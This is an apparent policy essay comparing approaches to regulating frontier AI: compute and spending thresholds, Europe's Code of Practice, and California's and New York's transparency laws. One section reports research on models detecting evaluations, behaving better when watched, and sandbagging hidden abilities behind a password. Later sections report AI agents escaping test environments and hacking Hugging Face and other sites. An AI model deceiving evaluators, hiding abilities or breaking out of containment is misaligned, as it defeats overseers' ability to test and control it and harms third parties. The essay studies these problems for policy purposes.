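Using a compute threshold only to decide which models must be tested answers the complaint that it covers harmless models, because a company whose model turns out to be harmless loses little more than the cost of testing it. The complaint that it misses dangerous models still stands, since nobody has to test models below the line.

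The earlier licensing example shows both effects. In it, 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Suppose officials test only the 20 models above a compute threshold, and 4 of these are dangerous.

| Models tested | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 20 above the line, 4 of them dangerous | 2.4 | 1.6 |
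| 20 above the line, 2 of them dangerous | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With a good threshold, officials do a fifth of the testing they would do without one and delay far fewer safe models, but they also stop slightly fewer dangerous ones. If efficiency gains then put another two dangerous models below the threshold, officials stop only half as many dangerous models as before. They may not notice the drop, because they are still testing 20 models.

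The dispute over filters is therefore mostly about how often dangerous abilities appear below the line. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Caputo (2025) argued that progress through pretraining was ending, which would undermine regulation that depended on it. Anthropic's figures suggest that a line at 10^26 had become a poor filter by 2026. They are weaker evidence against a line at 10^25, because McCandlish did not say that any leading model fell below it.

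### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to companies rather than models. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than changes in training methods, and that the set of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

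Some dangers do not depend on any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety tests. It might run dozens of small models together as a team more capable than one large model. A rule about companies can cover these dangers and avoids the question of when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it finds in its models, and report major decisions in between.

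The proposal compares AI companies to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Under the proposal, AI companies' duties could be very light, such as publishing test results, or very strict, like the oversight of nuclear plants. Its two proponents differ somewhat on which would be best.

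The main weakness of thresholds based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, used DeepSeek to make this point and advised against such thresholds. Its warning applies best to general measures such as the number of employees, by which even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small. Spending on AI research is a better measure, but a company that copied the leaders' methods cheaply could still stay below $1 billion.

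Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They are less worried that companies would split their research among subsidiaries, because courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking and labour law.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but a revenue threshold can take effect too late or not at all. A company may raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it sells anything, and a developer that gives its models away may never earn much from them.

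### Thresholds based on ability

The most direct approach is to cover models that can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. Altman preferred this to a compute threshold in 2023, and Hassabis proposed benchmarks for the same purpose in 2026. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write and update a definition based on relevant capabilities.

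Officials can measure a model's ability only once the model exists, so a threshold based on ability cannot trigger duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft. It also depends on tests that experts still dispute. Heim and Koessler add that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable, whereas cutting the computation used to train it would usually make it worse.

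Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious problem. A company could avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities, and the public learns about many of these abilities only because companies investigate them. A law can reduce the problem with the filter Heim and Koessler recommend, which uses compute or spending to decide who must test and the model's abilities to decide what happens next.

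### Whom the current lines cover

The two state transparency laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, combine a compute threshold with a financial one, as does Anthropic's proposal for federal law. The AI Act uses compute alone.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Financial threshold | Covers | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Any company offering such a model in the EU, whatever its size | General-purpose models below the line, unless the Commission designates them |
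| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties | Large companies, for their models above the line | Most Claude models of 2026; smaller companies, from the fullest duties |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Much the same models and companies as SB 53 |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10^25 | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Large companies, including those that spend heavily but sell little | Smaller companies, however capable their models |

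The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June counts either revenue or research spending, so it would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. Anthropic also allowed for a later threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may eventually need less computation.

On 30 November, David Sacks objected that a line at 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a fair criticism of a rule that uses 10^25 alone. Under the AI Act, a company that spends $7 million on a training run can have the same duties as one that spends $700 million. But Anthropic's framework exempts any company below both of its financial thresholds. Sacks also said that the leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed line.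 Four days later, McCandlish's figures put most of that year's Claude models at less than a tenth of Sacks's estimate.

The financial thresholds protect small companies but miss dangerous models that those companies make. Under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with $50 million in revenue could release a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without taking on any of the proposed duties, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act would cover that model. None of the four rules would automatically cover a specialised biology model trained with 10^23 operations.

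The rules also differ in how easily officials can correct them. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act lets the Commission change its thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. If the Commission found that dangerous models fell below 10^25, it could start lowering the threshold itself, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another bill.

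## Europe's Code of Practice, 2025 to 2026: how much testing to prescribe

A company whose model crosses the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations has four main duties under the AI Act. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. The Act does not say which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts addressed part of this gap in a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. During the drafting, companies repeatedly complained that the Code was too detailed.

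Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the four duties bind them either way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means.

### From four duties to a procedure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the duties into a sequence of steps. The company first writes a safety framework. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.

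The company compares the results with *risk tiers*, levels of ability it defined in advance. If a risk is unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. By release, it normally sends a report with its test results and reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office does not have to approve the report, so this is not a licensing system.

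In the hospital example, the developer would have had to test its safeguards against people as skilled at evading them as the likely attackers. After the attack, it would have two days to report serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, or five days to report only a serious security breach. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health or property.

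The first report can omit the analysis of why the safeguards failed, which partly addresses Anthropic's earlier objection to California's 72-hour deadline.

### Outside testing, draft by draft

A developer can miss a danger or play down an unwelcome result, so the drafters wanted independent evaluators to test models too. If the developer's tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous models and an evaluator using other methods catches 60 per cent of the rest, together they catch 84 per cent.

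Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The drafters changed the rule on outside testing each time.

| Version | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent testing, with the details left open |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for risks where the company could not show that its model added no danger to those already on sale, or where it lacked the expertise to judge |
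| Third draft, March 2025 | For every systemic risk identified, unless the model was derived from, or at least as safe as, one already on sale; from November 2025 |
| Final text, July 2025 | For systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model |

From the second draft onwards, a company could also go without outside testing if it had searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

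The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains the first change. Companies had told the drafters that there were too few evaluators, that outside testing could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it might lead to a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters narrowed the requirement and made clear that a company could reject an evaluator's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement.

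The comparison with pre-approval was wrong about who decides, since the evaluator had no veto, but it was fairer about the possible delay. The final Code suggests a public call of 20 business days to find evaluators, and treats at least 20 business days as enough time for most tests. Done in sequence, the two steps take about eight weeks. A company can avoid much of that delay by looking for evaluators while the model is still in training.

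*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) widened the requirement again and added a grace period until November 2025 in response to the complaint about scarce evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the wider requirement because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves, but thought the drafters had considerably weakened the safeguards as a whole since the first draft.

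Both exceptions in the final text have weaknesses. A company can use as its reference a model that was on sale before the Code appeared, even if no outsider ever tested it. But the new model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, so a model that advances the frontier will rarely qualify. The exception for companies that fail to find qualified outside evaluators leaves more room for abuse, since the company judges whether the candidates are qualified. The company must then count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give it.

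The companies' complaints about detail had more effect on the draft's figures for safety research. The second draft suggested that large developers spend 10 per cent of their research hours on exploratory safety research. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that a fixed share of working hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The objection was sound, because hours measure effort rather than safety. The drafters dropped the figures, although they had called them "potential" indicators and explained in March that they had never meant them to be compulsory.

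They also loosened the rules on security. The third draft required protection equivalent to a level set by the research organisation RAND to stop well-resourced non-state attackers. The final text lets each company choose which attackers to guard against, though these must include outside criminals and its own staff.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Before Microsoft signed, Brad Smith said the company aimed to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

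Google signed with reservations. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools. But the company warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe. PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign* quotes its three concerns: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The concerns about copyright and trade secrets are objections to particular clauses. The concern about approvals is harder to match to a clause, because the safety chapter requires companies to report to the AI Office but not to get its approval.

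Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the Code's rules on catastrophic risk. It said that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright chapter an overreach and considered other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation. It must still comply with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but has to show that it does so by some means other than the Code.

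Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). The second objection implies that Meta could accept the Act as legislators wrote it, but Kaplan also objected to European policy as a whole, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He named no clause in those remarks, so it is unclear from them which amendment would have satisfied Meta.

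Meta could have objected specifically to the Code's provisions on outside testing, which go further than the Act. The article setting out the Act's four duties requires evaluations but does not mention independent evaluators. They appear only in a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which refers to "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate. But a company that considers the Code's provisions excessive can decline to sign and defend its own methods to the Commission, as Meta chose to do.

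The signatures are limited evidence of support, since the Act already bound these companies and signing was the easier way to comply. Signing does show that they found the final text tolerable. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 a year earlier, although that bill required only a yearly audit and no outside test before release. Its decision to sign a stricter text in Europe is consistent with its stated objection to state laws, but also with simply accepting a law it could not stop.

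### Prescriptive, process and outcome rules

The dispute over detail is much older than AI. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lazer gave a standard account of it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguish rules by the stage at which the government intervenes. Process rules require a company to plan for risks, prescriptive rules specify what it must do, and outcome rules require it to achieve a result.

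In a food factory, a prescriptive rule might require cooking meat at a certain temperature for a certain time. An outcome rule would limit the bacteria in the finished product. A process rule would make the factory work out where contamination could occur, choose controls and keep records showing that the controls work. Coglianese and Lazer find prescriptive rules most suitable when companies are alike and the government knows which precautions work. Outcome rules suit cases where officials can measure the result. Process rules are most useful when companies differ and results are hard to measure.

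Frontier AI fits the last description well, because catastrophes are too rare to measure. If a rule allows each company at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a company whose true risk is 1 in 100 exceeds the limit tenfold but still has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. Officials could not wait for a catastrophe to reveal the breach, so they would have to judge the company by test results. An outcome rule for AI would therefore work only as well as those tests.

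The Code is mostly a process rule with some prescriptive parts, such as the reporting deadlines. For safeguards, the second draft preferred an "outcome-based approach" to a fixed list, arguing that a list might become outdated or even do harm. The adopted version is closer to a process rule, because each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung, Carlier and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with general principles while the risks are poorly understood, and probably adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty about what is required, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Anderljung later became one of the Code's vice-chairs.

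This is the best argument for the companies' position, but it has conditions that companies mention less often. Schuett and colleagues also want regulators to supervise closely how developers apply the principles, and to urgently build their own expertise. Without that supervision, a general principle does little to restrain a company that interprets it loosely.

### Wasted effort and self-grading

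Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the company had repeatedly run into this problem with its own safety framework. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter very little can end up "consuming 95% of our compliance efforts", while it discovers that some of the biggest dangers were never on the list. He added that a company can rewrite its own policy, but changing a law is much harder.

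Amodei gives no breakdown of the 95 per cent, and Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules. But the company wrote those requirements itself, with full knowledge of its models and no reason to create needless work, so officials would probably do no better. The waste matters most if skilled staff are scarcer than money. If 95 of a company's 100 safety specialists work on pointless requirements, it cannot quickly hire another 95 to look for new dangers. Even so, by the time he wrote this, Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing for a few specific dangers.

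Critics of process rules reply that such rules let companies grade themselves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates the problem. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for companies that want to follow the Code. One of its risk tiers covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before training such a model, the company must secure it against most thieves, and before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

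METR points out that the Code does not prescribe this tier or these safeguards, and that the safeguards might not be enough. Another company could set its threshold at 40 hours. A model that could handle 10-hour challenges would then trigger the extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second, and both companies could claim to be following their frameworks.

The Code limits this freedom by requiring a company to justify its tiers to the AI Office, which sees the full framework, and to use methods that are at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define the lesser standard of "best practice" as whatever the developers of these models accept as best. If all of them accept weak methods, only the "state of the art" standard can require better ones, and the AI Office needs enough expertise to say what that standard requires. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third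 draft drew largely on the companies' existing practices. This made the draft realistic but limited how much the Code could change what companies do.

### What safety tests can miss

Both sides rely on tests, and there is growing evidence that models behave differently when tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

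A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of these actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and they found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

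Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1 per cent of tests, so it would pass if the limit were 2 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of that 1 per cent.

Developers can also make a model hide particular abilities. Van der Weij, Hofstätter, Jaffe and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, trained models to do this unless the user supplied a password. An evaluator who could only chat with such a model might never find the hidden abilities. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

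This evidence supports the companies' case against writing a fixed list of tests into law, since testers need to change their methods as models get better at recognising tests. It also weakens the case for licensing, because officials would depend on the same tests. But it doesn't justify trusting a developer's own results. If a good score may be misleading, companies should rely on it less when deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders have more reason to examine the model's internal workings.

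The Code partly follows this reasoning. Companies must use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming on tests. They must also give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. In early 2025, the position paper in the German register had objected that "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond current norms. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but evaluators with too little access are easier to fool. The Code also requires a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities, but each company chooses the size of that margin.

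### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for models already on sale. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

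The Commission can impose these fines for a breach of the duties even if no harm has followed. This is the kind of pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic asked California to remove from SB 1047. But the first cases may concern incidents that have already happened. On 4 December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had signed the Code, and both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

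By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web. The companies that signed the Code promised to manage risks throughout a model's development, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not punish a company for failing to contain a model during testing, however much damage the model did outside the laboratory.

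## Transparency laws in California and New York, 2025 to 2026

Like Europe's Code of Practice, the transparency laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 require large developers to write and follow a safety framework. But they leave out most of the steps the Code specifies, and neither requires an independent evaluator to test models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. During its first year, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, and the law did not require any of the three companies to report the break-ins.

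### The California Report and "trust but verify"

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, on 17 June 2025. The group backed no particular bill. It warned that officials may impose useless measures if they act on thin evidence, but may act too late if they wait for more. It therefore recommended laws that produce evidence. Because developers know the most about their models, the group advised officials to draw on that expertise while making sure that other people can check the companies' claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

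The group cited the tobacco and oil industries as warnings because companies there had misrepresented important data. It found AI companies secretive, though it did not accuse them of misrepresentation. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for the effects of their models after release.

Bommasani and colleagues did not think publication would be enough, because developers cannot disclose risks they have not noticed. Thousands of outside researchers could look for such risks, with a wider range of backgrounds than a company's own staff and no commercial ties to it. The group therefore favoured independent evaluation, legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm.

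On 9 July, Wiener used these recommendations to expand SB 53 into a transparency rule for the largest developers, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributes the wider shift in state bills from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Under a transparency rule, legislators don't have to decide which precautions work or how much risk is too much, the two hardest questions in that dispute. Such a rule also requires little change from the leading companies, since most of them already published safety frameworks. CSIS observes that modest bills resembling existing industry practice became law while stricter ones did not.

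### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change to it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that describes the model's abilities and intended uses and summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must not make false or misleading statements about that risk. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. The California law exempts these summaries and all incident reports from public records requests.

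| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Company must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Company chooses the content and must follow it |
| Model that remains dangerous after testing | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
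| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Fines | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, even without harm |
| Lawsuits over harm | Courts consider the quality of the plan | No provision |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on catastrophic risk |

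SB 53 allows fines before any harm occurs, which the legislature had removed from SB 1047, but only when a company breaks a promise, misleads the public, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. If skipping a promised safeguard saved that company $5 million, it would still save money after paying one fine, unless a court counted several violations or customers left.

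Earlier drafts of California's bill were stricter. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes talks with the trade association TechNet and technical help from Anthropic while legislators were revising the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators dropped outside audits and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects. A co-sponsor told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final version (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

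The remaining requirements relied mostly on trusting developers rather than verifying their claims. A developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can report that it used none.

### The companies' positions on SB 53

On 12 August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed Europe's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The Code is stricter than SB 53, so accepting it would not have lowered the standard, but California would have depended on officials in Brussels to enforce it. Accepting a CAISI agreement would have replaced a binding duty with a voluntary agreement that the company and the agency could change or let lapse.

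The final law partly meets OpenAI's request. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer can satisfy some duties in California, New York and Illinois by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. This addresses the legitimate complaint about duplicated paperwork while keeping the duties in place.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. It still preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and it welcomed the bill's use of disclosure requirements instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had seen in SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) argued that without the law, competition could give companies more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also wanted the bill to require more detail from developers about their tests and safeguards, and to let regulators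 update the rules.

SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but it leaves out liability. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that transparency needed a stronger incentive. It endorsed SB 53 without one, and by mid-2026 it was again saying publicly that transparency was not enough.

Meta lobbied against SB 53 but called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which warned that California and New York might drive innovation elsewhere. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that many state AI bills burden people outside the state far more than they benefit people inside it, and that much of that burden falls on small developers. The criticism about small developers applies poorly to SB 53, because the law's compute and revenue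 thresholds exempt them from most or all of its duties.

The cost to large developers is probably modest too. If compliance cost each of ten companies $2 million a year, the total would be $20 million. The law would justify that cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by two percentage points, or that of a $400 billion catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. Whether it achieves either reduction depends on how companies and officials respond to the disclosures.

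### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Its first version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed the attorney general to seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

That month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and warned that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations could endanger smaller companies, though he said Anthropic had not settled on an official position. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had written it to spare small companies. His argument was stronger, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. Clark's complaint about the size of the fines was fairer, though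 a court could have imposed much less than the $10 million maximum.

CCIA misleadingly objected that RAISE would make developers liable for what third parties did with their models. The bill addressed harm that users might cause, but it gave victims no new right to sue and allowed the attorney general to fine developers for their own failures.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes. KPMG explains that, under this unusual procedure, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes the agreed changes as a separate bill, which it introduced on 6 January 2026. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) sets out how the changes removed the ban on risky releases, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and brought the act close to SB 53. New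 York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed RAISE Act while repeating that they wanted a federal law. Anthropic had opposed a 72-hour deadline in California but welcomed New York's act despite its 72-hour deadline. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put RAISE on its list of the ten worst state AI policies, so the amendments did not win over people who object to this kind of law altogether.

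By June 2026, OpenAI was describing the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". Illinois also requires independent audits, but the three laws otherwise have nearly identical definitions and duties, which greatly weakens OpenAI's earlier argument that state laws would create a patchwork.

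### An alleged breach in February 2026

The first public test of SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework required special safeguards for models rated a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.3-Codex that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without the safeguards.

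OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model posed high cyber risk and could also act independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model.

That clarification shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises. OpenAI wrote the rule, then explained what it meant when it released the model the rule applied to. A court could decide that the original wording bound the company, but a judge would have little basis for that ruling if the drafter could plausibly claim to have meant something else. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law set a low floor, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.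 The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The dispute also supports the case for transparency. Without a published framework and safety report, an outside group could not have compared what OpenAI promised with what it did. Fewer people would have noticed the ambiguity, and OpenAI would have had less reason to correct it.

Companies are harder to compare because each developer sets its own risk levels, as under Europe's Code. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, one developer has designed a governance framework specifically to fit the three state laws. If others do the same, their documents may cover the same topics, but readers will still not be able to tell whose safeguards are better unless the companies also measure the same things.

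### The hacks that companies did not have to report

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that none of these incidents triggered the California law.

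The main reason is how SB 53 defines a reportable incident. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face hack fell short of the threshold. Even the hospital attack might not qualify, because it caused exactly $1 billion in damage and the law requires more.

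McCandlish blamed the 10^26 compute threshold for the gap. Lowering the threshold would bring more models under the law, but a hack that caused too little harm would still not be reportable.

Such a narrow definition defeats much of the purpose of a law meant to produce evidence. Suppose AI models cause one catastrophe every 20 years and 100 lesser break-ins every year. Officials would wait 20 years on average for their first report if companies had to report only catastrophes, but would have 100 cases to learn from in the first year if companies also had to report break-ins. The real number of minor failures may be much higher. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong.

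Companies did not reliably disclose incidents voluntarily. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed, according to Mission Local. Companies may have reported other incidents to California, but the public cannot request those reports, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

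According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future incidents may not be. The failure in California was therefore a fault in one definition, which the state could correct without giving up transparency rules.

Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. He has a point, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. But it used the same compute threshold, and its final text exempted training and evaluation from some of its safety duties. The bill might have alerted officials to the hack without preventing it. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

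On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make that kind of update. It proposed that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and that the law require stronger security throughout development. The proposal would define an incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers the Hugging Face hack, but perhaps not the hijacking of a website from which the agents took nothing confidential. Still, the request was specific enough for legislators to adopt or amend, unlike OpenAI's 2024 call for a federal framework.

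*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes his accusation that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. Bonta was thus challenging the quality of OpenAI's precautions, for which SB 53 sets no minimum.

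### How far transparency can go

Two reviews in the autumn of 2026 judged transparency a good start. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53. It calls the law a "critical first step" and urges California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

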